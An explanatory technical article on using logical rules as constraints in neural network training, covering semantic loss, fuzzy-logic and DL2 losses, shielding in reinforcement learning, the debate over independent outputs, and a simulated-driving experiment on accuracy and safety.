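# Logical rules as constraints on neural networks: effects on accuracy and safety, and where the benefit stops

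## What a logical rule adds to a neural network's training

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following steps written by a programmer. A logical rule, or logical constraint, is a statement known before training that the network's answers should satisfy, such as "a traffic light is never red and green at once". Research on combining the two is called neuro-symbolic AI. In *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey of the field, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) found that researchers add rules to improve accuracy, learn from less data, or guarantee that certain outputs never occur. A method that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

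### Outputs, losses and gradient descent

A network consists of units called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its incoming connections, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The values of the last neurons are the network's outputs.

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which boxes mark cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other road users. Each box has labels drawn from a set of 41, including "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". A network trained on these videos produces a number between 0 and 1 for each label on each box. The system reports the label if the number exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5.

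Suppose the network gives one box 0.60 for red and 0.55 for green, and the light is red. The loss measures how far this output is from the correct one, and is 0 for a perfect output. A common loss, cross-entropy, treats the outputs as probabilities and sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct values. Here the correct values are "red" (0.60) and "not green" (0.45), so the loss is −ln 0.60 − ln 0.45, or about 1.31.

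Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L changes as w increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this over many examples. Only the slope moves the weights, so a rule can affect training only by changing the slope.

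### A rule as a set of allowed outputs

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a rule as a function C that assigns to each input x a non-empty set C(x) of allowed outputs. An output y breaks the rule when it lies outside C(x). For the rule "not both red and green" (¬Red ∨ ¬Green), C(x) is the same for every image and contains every combination of the two labels except the one with both. Other rules depend on the input, such as "anything with these features belongs to this class".

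A few hundred short rules can exclude nearly all combinations of labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules for the driving videos, 214 of which state only that two labels exclude each other. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules leave 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 440,000.

The definition does not require the correct answer to lie inside C(x). Wang and colleagues call a rule noise-free if the correct answer always does, and otherwise give it a noise rate, which is the share of cases in which the correct answer breaks the rule. In *ROAD-R* the noise rate is zero by construction, because the team kept only rules that every annotated box satisfied. They dropped "nothing moves both towards and away", which some boxes broke because of annotators' mistakes. They also left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which real pedestrians break.

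### Where the rule enters

**The loss.** The most common approach adds a second number to the one that training already reduces:

total loss = task loss + λ × rule loss

The task loss, such as cross-entropy, compares outputs with the labelled data. The rule loss grows as outputs depart from the rule, and the rule weight λ sets how much this loss counts. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this form, and so do Wang and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the rule loss is the probability that the network assigns to forbidden outputs. For the traffic light above, this is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 if the two labels are treated as independent. Computing the rule loss requires no labels, so training can also use unlabelled images.

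A rule in the loss is a soft constraint, so training favours outputs that follow it, but some may still break it. *HardNet++ (2026)*, a paper on enforcing constraints in control problems, notes that penalties during training don't guarantee that the network will satisfy the constraints once it is in use.

A system can also apply the rule to the network's predictions. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a final layer that sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. In the example, where red and green cannot both be lit, the network assigns 0.33 to both lights, 0.27 to red alone, 0.22 to green alone and 0.18 to neither. Removing the 0.33 and dividing the other values by the remaining 0.67 gives about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. This is a hard constraint, meaning that the system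 is built so that its outputs cannot break the rule. A simpler version corrects a trained network's predictions without changing the network, which suits a company whose model is a black box.

Most classifiers already contain a hard logical rule. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes softmax, the standard last step when a network must choose one of several categories, as encoding "exactly one of these is true". Less regular rules are harder to build in. For example, MultiplexNet, an output-layer method, cannot represent rules that depend on the input, according to *DisjunctiveNet* (2026).

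Some networks control an agent, a program that acts step by step and learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a component called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe action after it has chosen. One of the paper's examples of a suitable rule is "Never jump a red light." Because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, the shield has to look ahead, which requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. The shield therefore guarantees only the stated safety property, and only if the model is correct.

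Rules on a network's outputs or actions are usually hard constraints, but they don't have to be. Pranger and Könighofer's *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that lets the user set how much risk to tolerate. One code example allows any action with at most a 5 per cent risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky one.

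The difference between soft and hard rules matters most when the rule is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues observe that a hard layer can never output a valid answer that its rule mistakenly excludes, whereas the same rule in the loss only biases training. A soft rule lets the network compromise between the rule and the data, but doesn't guarantee that its outputs will satisfy the rule.

### From KBANN to rule losses

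The earliest systems in the survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote rules directly into the network's structure. KBANN, which Shavlik and Towell introduced in 1989, turned known facts into input neurons, intermediate conclusions into hidden neurons and final conclusions into output neurons, then perturbed the weights slightly before training on examples. It could not handle rules that refer back to one another in a circle, but by 1999 CIL²P, by d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha, could. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that when rules exist only as starting weights, further training may erase them. Later work put the rule into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Diligenti and colleagues did so in 2012 with semantic-based regularization, and the approach spread from the middle of the decade. In 2016 Hu and colleagues trained networks to imitate a "teacher" network that respected the rules,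 and in 2017 Stewart and Ermon trained object detectors without labels, using losses they had designed by hand for each problem. The semantic loss of 2018 and DL2 of 2019 translated rules into losses automatically. None of these losses guarantees that the rule will hold, so later methods such as MultiplexNet built the rule into the network's output layer.

### Error, violation and harm

Experiments with rules report several quantities that are easy to confuse. Task error measures disagreement with the correct labels. The violation rate is the share of outputs, or of predicted probability, that breaks the rule. Harm is real-world damage, such as a collision or an injury.

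Every violation of a noise-free rule is an error, but a network can make many errors without violating the rule. For example, a network that labels a red light only as "green" satisfies the rule "not both red and green", yet this is the mistake most likely to send a car into a junction. Labelling the light both red and green breaks the rule but does no damage if the car brakes whenever "red" is among the labels.

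Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video models trained without the rules and found that more than 90 per cent of predictions broke at least one of the 243 rules. Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer violations, since RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but broke the rules more often. The violation totals also mix very different failures. For example, a network that outputs no labels breaks two rules on every box, because each box must contain some agent.

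A model that breaks a logical rule more often is not necessarily less accurate, and the violations may do little harm. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one, two and up to ten years. This risk cannot fall as the period lengthens. Yet for over 99 per cent of patients, the neural networks predicted a lower risk for a longer period than for a shorter one. Random forests, an older method that averages many decision trees, did so for around 20 per cent, but they had the lowest accuracy at five years. The team judged that the violations had limited direct effect in the real world.

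Breaking a rule is sometimes safer than following it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning (2025)*, a survey of automated driving, gives the example of a car that swerves into the wrong lane to reduce the harm of an unavoidable crash. *SpecEval (2025)*, a study of how well language models follow written guidelines, found a similar problem with a rule that models should prevent imminent harm but also avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong. Automated judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would have prevented the harm.

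A rule that sounds protective can hide a danger. In March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any designated crossing. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite the accident in arguing for explicit requirements. But a vision system that enforced "pedestrians cross at crossings" as a hard constraint on its labels could not have described that scene correctly. Counting rule violations measures safety only to the extent that the rule covers the danger, and writing a rule that covers all of it may be impossible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* argues that a foolproof specification could require listing exponentially many unacceptable behaviours, which is a problem for any method that certifies a system against a written specification.

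### Why error and violations might fall together, and why they might not

One would expect both to fall because the rule excludes wrong answers. When the output layer removed "both lights" in the example above, the probability of the correct answer, red alone, rose from 0.27 to 0.40. With a noise-free rule, this step can never lower the probability of the correct answer, because it removes only wrong answers.

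A rule in the loss works less directly. Many settings of the weights may fit the labelled examples equally well, and the rule penalizes those that produce impossible outputs on other images. Wang and colleagues show that narrowing the choice in this way reduces the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. However, d'Avila Garcez and Odense ask that the rule both agree with the data and supply information that the data do not easily reveal.

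The case against starts from the sum in the total loss. Training reduces the total, and a change can lower the total while raising the task loss. Two possible changes to the output for the red light show how, with the forbidden probability as the rule loss:

| Output for red and green | Task loss | Rule loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.55 (starting point) | 1.31 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 4.61 |
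| 0.60 and 0.20 (green lowered) | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| 0.20 and 0.55 (red lowered) | 2.41 | 0.11 | 2.52 | 3.51 |

Lowering green corrects the answer and improves every column. Lowering red leaves the system reporting a green light. This change increases the total loss at λ = 1 but reduces it at λ = 10. The rule loss alone is slightly lower for the wrong answer than for the right one, so it doesn't help choose between them on an unlabelled image. On a labelled image, the correct change still gives the lowest total loss, but a network with limited capacity cannot always make the best change for every image at once.

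Wang and colleagues argue that adding the rule loss biases training towards a worse network unless the network with the lowest error also has the lowest violation rate. This can happen even with a noise-free rule, but a noisy rule conflicts directly with accuracy because it penalises some correct answers.

The two arguments are compatible. The benefit arises because there are too few labelled examples to determine what the network learns, while the bias remains however many examples there are and can grow with λ. This is consistent with a 2018 driving experiment in which error and unsafe outputs both fell until the rule weight became too high.

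## How a rule becomes a loss that training can reduce

A logical rule is either kept or broken. If the rule loss were 1 for a broken rule and 0 for a kept one, a small change in a weight would almost never alter it, so its slope would be zero almost everywhere and gradient descent could not reduce it. Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no value with a number that changes gradually with the network's outputs. The slopes of that number determine which outputs training corrects and by how much.

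The examples below use one traffic light. A network gives probability 0.8 to "red" and 0.6 to "green", and the rule is "not both".

### Semantic loss

Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule:

semantic loss = −ln Σ P(x), summed over every combination x that satisfies the rule

Here P(x) is the product of one factor per label, which is pᵢ if label i is true in x and 1 − pᵢ if it is false. For the traffic light, red alone has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, green alone 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and neither 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These add up to 0.52, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. The remaining 0.48 is the probability of red and green together, which the rule forbids.

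The loss is 0 when the forbidden combinations have no probability, and it grows without limit as their probability approaches 1. In their analysis, Wang and colleagues used the forbidden probability itself as the rule loss, which would be 0.48 here. Both versions change the outputs in the same direction, but the logarithm makes the slopes steeper, by a factor of 1/0.52 in this example and by a larger factor for worse violations.

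Xu and colleagues derived this formula from a list of axioms. The most important is monotonicity, which requires that if one rule implies another, the stricter rule's loss is at least as large. "Exactly one light is on" implies "not both", and its loss is −ln(0.32 + 0.12), or 0.82, compared with 0.65 for "not both". Two rules with the same meaning imply each other, so they must have the same loss however they are worded. For example, "not both" and "if red, then not green" both give 0.65.

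Another axiom requires a rule about a single label to give the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A labelled example is then a very strict rule: "red and not green" has a loss of −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or 1.14. When two rules concern separate sets of outputs, the loss for both together must be the sum of their losses. The last axiom requires the loss to behave like the logarithm of a probability when two rules exclude each other. Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function that meets all the axioms, apart from a constant factor. Their proof relies heavily on the last axiom, which anyone who doesn't already want a log-probability has little reason to accept.

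### Which light the rule turns off

The slope of the semantic loss for each light depends on the probability of the other one:

slope for red = P(green) / P(rule holds) = 0.6 / 0.52 ≈ 1.15

slope for green = P(red) / P(rule holds) = 0.8 / 0.52 ≈ 1.54

Gradient descent lowers both probabilities, and it lowers green faster because green started lower. If training could adjust the two probabilities directly in very small steps, green would reach 0 when red was still at about 0.53. (The difference r² − g² stays at 0.28 throughout.)

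The imbalance is larger in a real network because training changes a score, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability p. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for red and 0.24 for green. Multiplying these by the loss's slopes with respect to the two probabilities gives slopes of 0.18 and 0.37 with respect to the scores, so the rule acts about twice as strongly on green.

This is the right correction if the light is red. If the light is green, the rule lowers the correct answer faster than the wrong one. A label can prevent this only if the rule weight λ is low enough. For an image labelled "green, not red", the cross-entropy slope for green is −1/0.6, or −1.67, while the rule contributes +1.54λ. With λ = 1, green still rises slightly. Above about λ = 1.08, green falls, at least until the label has brought red down.

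An unlabelled image has no label to counter the rule, so the rule mostly reinforces whichever answer the network already prefers. Xu and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on a base model that already predicts well. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so training on other images can change its answer for this one. Their paper shows pictures of clothing that the base model misclassified with high confidence but the model trained with semantic loss classified correctly.

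### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic assigns every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and calculates the truth of a compound statement from its parts. A network's outputs can serve as the truth values. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and "and" becomes a function called a t-norm. A t-norm's result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and equals one input when the other is 1. Several functions meet these conditions, and each t-norm T has a matching "or", 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). Reading "if a, then c" as "not a, or c" gives the last column below.

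| Translation | a and b | a or b | if a, then c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ac |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

The rule loss is 1 minus the rule's truth value. The rule "not both red and green" means "not red, or not green", and those two parts have truth values of 0.2 and 0.4. The rule's truth value is 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52 under the product translation, 0.4 under Gödel and 0.6 under Łukasiewicz.

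| Rule loss | Value | Slope for red | Slope for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

For this rule, the product loss equals the forbidden probability partly because of how the rule is worded. Fuzzy losses can change when a rule is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. If the rule instead lists what it allows, as "red and not green, or green and not red, or neither", the product loss rises from 0.48 to 0.55 and the Łukasiewicz loss doubles to 0.8, while the semantic loss stays at 0.65. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they applied Łukasiewicz operators to the rule "exactly one digit is correct". One wording gave a constant value, and another varied by less than 0.01, too little to train on.

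The slopes differ even more than the values. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) examined the slopes of a large collection of fuzzy operators and found many unsuitable for training, including some of the best known. They looked for two faults: slopes that vanish over a whole range of inputs, which leaves training without a signal, and operators that have a nonzero slope for only one of their inputs.

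Gödel's operators have the second fault. They put all of the correction on green, and would do so even if red were at 0.61 and green at 0.60. A tiny change in the values can therefore reverse the correction, and training can get stuck. For the rule "(a or b) and (not a, or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, gradient descent raises a until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again, and never reaches a solution. From random starting points, gradient descent solved this rule only 88.8 per cent of the time.

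With the Łukasiewicz loss, the probabilities of both lights fall at the same rate until they add up to 1, where the slopes become zero and the correction stops. From 0.8 and 0.6, they fall to 0.6 and 0.4, which still gives the forbidden combination a probability of 0.24. This may do no harm, since a system with a threshold of 0.5 would now report only red.

Vanishing slopes are a bigger problem when a system joins many rules with "and". The Łukasiewicz "and" of n rules has a nonzero slope only if their average truth exceeds (n − 1)/n. For the 243 driving rules of *ROAD-R*, that threshold is about 0.996, so the loss would give no signal until the network obeyed the rules almost perfectly. Gödel's "and" applies the whole correction to the rule with the lowest truth value. If that value is low because of a genuine exception, such as a black raven covered in red paint, the whole correction pushes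 the network to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The product "and" joins rules by multiplying their truth values. Every rule gets a slope, but that slope is the product of the other rules' truth values, so it is small when many rules are failing. Taking the logarithm solves this by turning the product into a sum, which makes each rule's slope 1 divided by its own truth value, as in cross-entropy. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) recommends this log-product for joining rules, along with the product versions of "or" and "if-then".

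### Rules of the form "if a, then c"

Logic allows two inferences from the rule "if a, then c". Modus ponens infers that c is true when a is true, and modus tollens infers that a is false when c is false. Training applies both by degrees, since it can make the rule truer by raising the truth value of c or lowering that of a. For example, suppose the rule is "if red, then not green", and the network's output gives "red" a value of 0.8 and "not green" a value of 0.4. Modus ponens corresponds to raising "not green", which lowers "green", and modus tollens corresponds to lowering "red".

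The product version, known as the Reichenbach implication, follows both patterns closely. Its slope for c is a, so it raises the "then" part most when the "if" part is likely. It lowers a with strength 1 − c, so it lowers the "if" part most when the "then" part is unlikely. Together, the two corrections can produce odd results. van Krieken and colleagues give the example of the rule "ravens are black" with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Training can end at 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black", so the network becomes certain of the colour because of a raven that it no longer detects.

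The Gödel version in the table makes only one of the two corrections, depending on whether c or 1 − a is larger. The Łukasiewicz version makes both equally until a is no greater than c, then makes neither.

Fuzzy logicians often use a different family of "if-then" operators, which count the rule as fully true whenever a ≤ c. Otherwise, Gödel's operator returns c, so its slope for a is always zero and training cannot apply modus tollens. Wording therefore matters again, because "if red, then not green" lowers only green and "if green, then not red" lowers only red, although the two rules mean the same thing. When a > c, the Goguen operator returns c/a, and its slope for c is 1/a, which is largest when the "if" part is least likely. With 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black", the slope for "black" is 10.

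When a network reports a raven that isn't black, the object is more likely to be something else than a black raven seen badly, because most things are not ravens. This is why modus tollens, which corrects the "if" part of a rule, matters. Van Krieken and colleagues measured how often each correction was right, using handwritten digits and rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". With the product operators, 8 per cent of the total correction went to the "then" part, and 72 per cent of that was right. Gödel's second operator applied all of its correction to the "then" part and was right 11 per cent of the time, about the level of chance. Corrections to the "if" part under the product operators were right 99 per cent of the time, but random ones might have done nearly as well, because the "if" part was usually false. Favouring corrections to the "if" part can also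 lead a network to satisfy a rule by never detecting the situation to which it applies.

### DL2 and rules about numbers

DL2, a system by Fischer and colleagues, starts from comparisons between numbers. It assigns 0 to a true statement and a positive number to a false one, so the result can serve directly as a loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, give its translation rules:

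- "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B
- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B
- "if A, then B" becomes "not A, or B"

DL2 has no general "not". It reverses the comparison instead, so "not x ≤ y" becomes "y < x".

Whoever writes a rule must therefore decide which comparison expresses it. For the traffic light, "P(red) ≤ 0 or P(green) ≤ 0" gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Replacing the thresholds of 0 with 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and its slopes are 0.1 for red and 0.3 for green. "P(red) + P(green) ≤ 1" gives 0.4, the same as Łukasiewicz. The loss can also depend on the units. DL2 scores 21 ≤ 20 as a violation of 1, but the same quantities in units a thousand times smaller, 21,000 ≤ 20,000, as a violation of 1,000. Flinkow and colleagues' fuzzy comparison gives both the same loss because it divides the difference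 by the sum of the two sizes.

DL2's "and" avoids the faults of the fuzzy versions. The loss has a slope of 1 for each broken part of the rule, whatever the state of the others, so improving any broken part lowers the loss. Gödel's "and" lacks this property because it gives 0.1 whether the two parts score 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.2.

Flinkow and colleagues conclude that DL2's "if-then" cannot perform modus tollens, but they seem to have made a sign error. They write the loss as c(1 − a), where a and c are the losses of the "if" and "then" parts. The slope with respect to a is −c, so gradient descent raises a when c is positive. This lowers confidence in the "if" part when the "then" part is not satisfied, as modus tollens requires.

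DL2 can also handle rules about inputs that are not in the training data, such as "the answer must not change for any image close to this one". There are too many nearby images to check each one, so DL2 alters the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the rule loss, and then trains the network on the worst image it finds.

### The cost of exact semantic loss

A fuzzy or DL2 loss can be computed in one pass through the rule as written. Semantic loss requires a sum over all allowed combinations, and the rules of *ROAD-R* allow nearly five million. Computing it directly would mean adding up that many products for every box at every training step.

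The general task, weighted model counting, is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm is fast for every rule, so Xu and colleagues use software to convert the rule once, before training, into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition turns the circuit into a formula for the probability that the rule holds. One pass up the circuit gives the loss and one pass down gives all the slopes, in time proportional to the circuit's size.

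The conversion must produce a circuit in which the inputs of each "or" gate exclude each other and the inputs of each "and" gate share no labels. For the rule "not red, or not green", adding the probabilities of the two parts gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is too high because it double-counts the case where neither label is true. The equivalent rule "not red, or (red and not green)" gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. For "exactly one of n labels", a good circuit reduces the work from about n² steps to about n. For some other rules, the conversion itself is too slow.

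One response is to stop the conversion early and use the partial circuit. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the rule holds, but the slopes can be badly wrong. Suppose the partial circuit for the traffic light contains only "red alone". Its value is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which increases with the probability of red. Training would therefore raise that probability, while the full semantic loss would lower it.

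Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen address this problem with LUBAC, a method described in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026). It builds a second circuit from the forbidden combinations that the software has found so far. Subtracting their probability from 1 gives an upper bound, and the two circuits together limit how far the estimated slopes can be from the true ones. The second circuit adds almost no running time, but the bounds can be loose, and an estimated slope may still not match the true direction. They tested LUBAC by learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, which are probability models without neural layers. Training with both circuits gave more stable results than training with one, although a single circuit sometimes generalised better.

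### The dispute over independent outputs

Every calculation so far has multiplied 0.8 by 0.6 to get the probability of "both lights", which assumes that the two outputs are independent given the image. Most systems of this kind make the same assumption. It lets a network with n labels use only n outputs instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show what it costs. Suppose an image is too blurred to tell which light is on. A sensible answer would be 50 per cent for red alone and 50 per cent for green alone. Independent outputs cannot express this. If each light has probability 0.5, "both" has probability 0.25 and the rule is partly broken. Semantic loss reaches zero only if one of the lights has probability exactly 0, so training on the rule favours certainty that the image doesn't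 justify.

The paper proves that, for rules in general, independent outputs bring the semantic loss to zero only if some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed values are enough to guarantee the rule. Solutions can also be separated by outputs with a high loss, as with "exactly one light is on", where the only two solutions are red alone and green alone. Some hard constraints rescale the probabilities in a final layer, which can turn independent outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 into a probability of one third for each of the three allowed combinations. But semantic loss acts on the outputs before rescaling, so it would still drive them towards certainty.

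A network with a separate output for each combination can represent the 50–50 answer, but when van Krieken and colleagues trained such a model on the traffic-light rule alone, most of its solutions were close to certainty. The Łukasiewicz loss doesn't force a choice, because it is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1 or less. The researchers suggest this may explain why it often works well in practice.

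In reply, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the 2024 paper studied a "truncated" loss, which covers only examples that satisfy the rule. In their version, each example is labeled by whether the rule holds, and an example that breaks it adds −ln(1 − P(rule holds)) to the loss.

One experiment used handwritten digits to represent two lights, with one meaning "on" and zero meaning "off". The rule was that at most one light could be on. Two networks each read one digit, and the only label was whether the pair obeyed the rule. When trained on both pairs that obeyed the rule and pairs that broke it, the networks learned to recognise the individual digits almost perfectly. Without the pairs that broke it, they predicted "both off" for every image, including those with both lights on. A single network with one output for each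 of the four combinations did worse than the two independent networks. It recognised the forbidden combination, but whenever the lights obeyed the rule, it gave most of the probability to the same allowed combination, regardless of the images.

The experiment shows that independent outputs can learn well when the data contain enough information, but not that the 2024 paper used the wrong loss. Xu and colleagues' definition of semantic loss has no term for examples that break the rule, and if a rule always holds, there are no such examples to collect. If real traffic lights are never red and green at once, no photograph of one will show both. The reply's stronger point is that semantic loss is normally used with a task loss. The theorem describes the minima of the rule loss alone, and labels can supply the information that the rule lacks.

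van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered that the digit test was unusually easy. An example that breaks "not both" reveals both digits, since both must be ones. Once a network can recognise a one, it can work out the zeros from the other examples.

Another experiment used a rule in which the label shows only whether the two digits differ, so the labels never reveal which digit is which. A network that reads every zero as a one and every one as a zero gets all these labels right. All 20 training runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped the digits, with high confidence. These networks could not express uncertainty by giving each digit a 50–50 probability, because the predicted label would then have been 50–50 as well.

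A network with one output per combination learned to divide its probability equally between the two readings, but only when trained with a different loss that rewards an even spread. On the original traffic-light test, that network identified 76 per cent of the digits, against 99.9 per cent for independent outputs. A third design, which predicts the first digit and then uses it to predict the second, also reached 99.9 per cent on that test with semantic loss. But when the label revealed only whether the digits differed, this design with semantic loss was as overconfident as the independent outputs. The even-spread loss largely corrected the overconfidence but reduced the design's score on the traffic-light test to 89 per cent.

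## The driving experiment in which error and danger both fell

Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, trained networks to predict the steering of a simulated car, using a fuzzy rule loss for two rules about the edges of the road. They report in the abstract that the rules improved both accuracy and safety, and that the improvement grew as the rules were given more weight. In the results section, they add that the gain ended when this weight, λ, became too high.

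### The recordings and the two rules

The data come from TORCS, an open-source 3D racing simulator. A simple control program drove on ten tracks with no other cars, aiming for a fixed speed and a fixed position on the road, while the researchers recorded 17 frames per second. Each frame contains a front-camera image, sensor readings such as the car's speed and its angle to the track, and the program's actions. A network trained on these recordings learns to predict those actions.

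In dataset A, the program always drove the same way. For dataset B, the researchers randomly changed some of its settings, such as the position it aimed for, which made its driving more varied and harder to predict.

The rules apply only near the edges. Track position is 0 at the centre of the road, −1 at the right edge and +1 at the left edge. If c is the predicted steering angle minus the car's angle to the track, the rules are:

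- if track position is below −0.75, then c > 0
- if track position is above 0.75, then c < 0

Both rules require the car to steer back towards the middle. Suppose the car is at −0.8, its angle to the track is 0.10 and the network predicts a steering angle of 0.04. Then c is −0.06, which breaks the first rule.

### A data head and a logic head

The network has a shared part and two branches, a data head and a logic head. The shared part processes recent sensor readings with two ordinary layers and an LSTM, a component that carries information from one moment to the next. The data head combines this part's output with features from the camera images to predict steering and acceleration. Its task loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values. The baseline uses the data head without the logic head, and its design follows the winning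 entry in a contest to predict steering from video.

The logic head is a Logic Tensor Network, a method that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016 for training networks on statements in fuzzy logic. It contains a small network that takes the sensor readings and the data head's output and makes its own prediction of the steering angle, between −1 and 1. The statement "steering is at least t" has a truth value of 1 if it holds. Otherwise its truth value is

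1 − ((t − steering) / 2)²

where 2 is the width of the steering range. In the example, t is 0.10 and the steering falls short by 0.06, so the truth value is 1 − 0.03², or 0.9991. A shortfall of 0.6 would give 0.91. Small violations therefore add almost nothing to the loss, and their slopes are small too. If the data contain no frames near an edge, the rules count as satisfied and have no effect on training.

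The logic head also learns from a third statement, that its predicted steering equals the recorded steering. Its loss combines the three truth values:

logic loss = 1 − [S + w(L + R)] / (1 + 2w)

total loss = task loss + λ × logic loss

S is the truth value of the steering statement, L and R are the truth values of the two rules, and w sets how much each rule counts relative to S. The rules act directly on the logic head's prediction. They affect the data head only indirectly, mainly by changing the layers that the two heads share.

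### What happened as λ rose

Ghosh and colleagues kept w fixed and varied λ. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest and repeating until every fifth has served as the test set. They scored both heads on the MSE for steering and on a measure they call danger:

danger = Σ max(c, 0) over frames with track position ≥ 0.75
  + Σ max(−c, 0) over frames with track position ≤ −0.75

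The example above would add 0.06 to the danger score. Frames that obey the rules or were taken in the middle of the road add nothing.

On dataset A, the data head's MSE and danger both fell as λ rose. When λ was too high, training got worse, especially for the logic head.

On dataset B, the data head started with a higher MSE than on dataset A, but the logic head started with a lower danger score. The researchers suggest that the wider range of track positions helped the model learn the rules. The data head's MSE fell as λ rose, but the logic head's danger score rose when λ became too high.

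The head trained directly on the rules broke them more when λ was very high. This is surprising, because if a high λ traded accuracy for compliance with the rules, danger would keep falling while the MSE rose. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the rules become "too strict to enforce", but λ doesn't change what the rules require. It also doesn't change the balance between steering accuracy and rules within the logic loss, because it multiplies both. A training failure, such as one caused by steps that are too large, would fit the result better, though they did not test for one. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend a very high λ when the rules need strict enforcement, which conflicts with this result.

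### The second method and the obstacle task

The second method has no logic head. It adds the rule loss directly to the task loss and trains with proximal gradient descent, which divides each update into two steps. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the task loss, which gives provisional weights v. The second step finds the weights u that minimise

½‖u − v‖² + ηλ × rule loss(u)

where η is the step size. The first term keeps the new weights close to the provisional ones. Suppose there is a single weight, v is 0.5, the rule loss is u² and ηλ is 2. The minimum is at u = 0.1. An ordinary gradient step on the same rule loss would move the weight from 0.5 to −1.5, far past the best value of 0. The proximal step avoids overshooting even when λ is high, as long as the computer can solve the minimisation accurately. For complicated rules, the researchers approximate the solution by gradient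 descent.

The first experiment uses a toy road with two lanes of five positions each and an obstacle at the third position of the left lane. The car should move to the right lane before the obstacle and return after passing it. At each position, the training data contain the best action with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The rule forbids turning left from the left lane or right from the right lane, because the car would hit the kerb.

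Without the rule, the network gave the dangerous left turn at the first position a probability of about 0.1, the same as in the data. With the rule and λ = 1, the probability fell to 0.0093.

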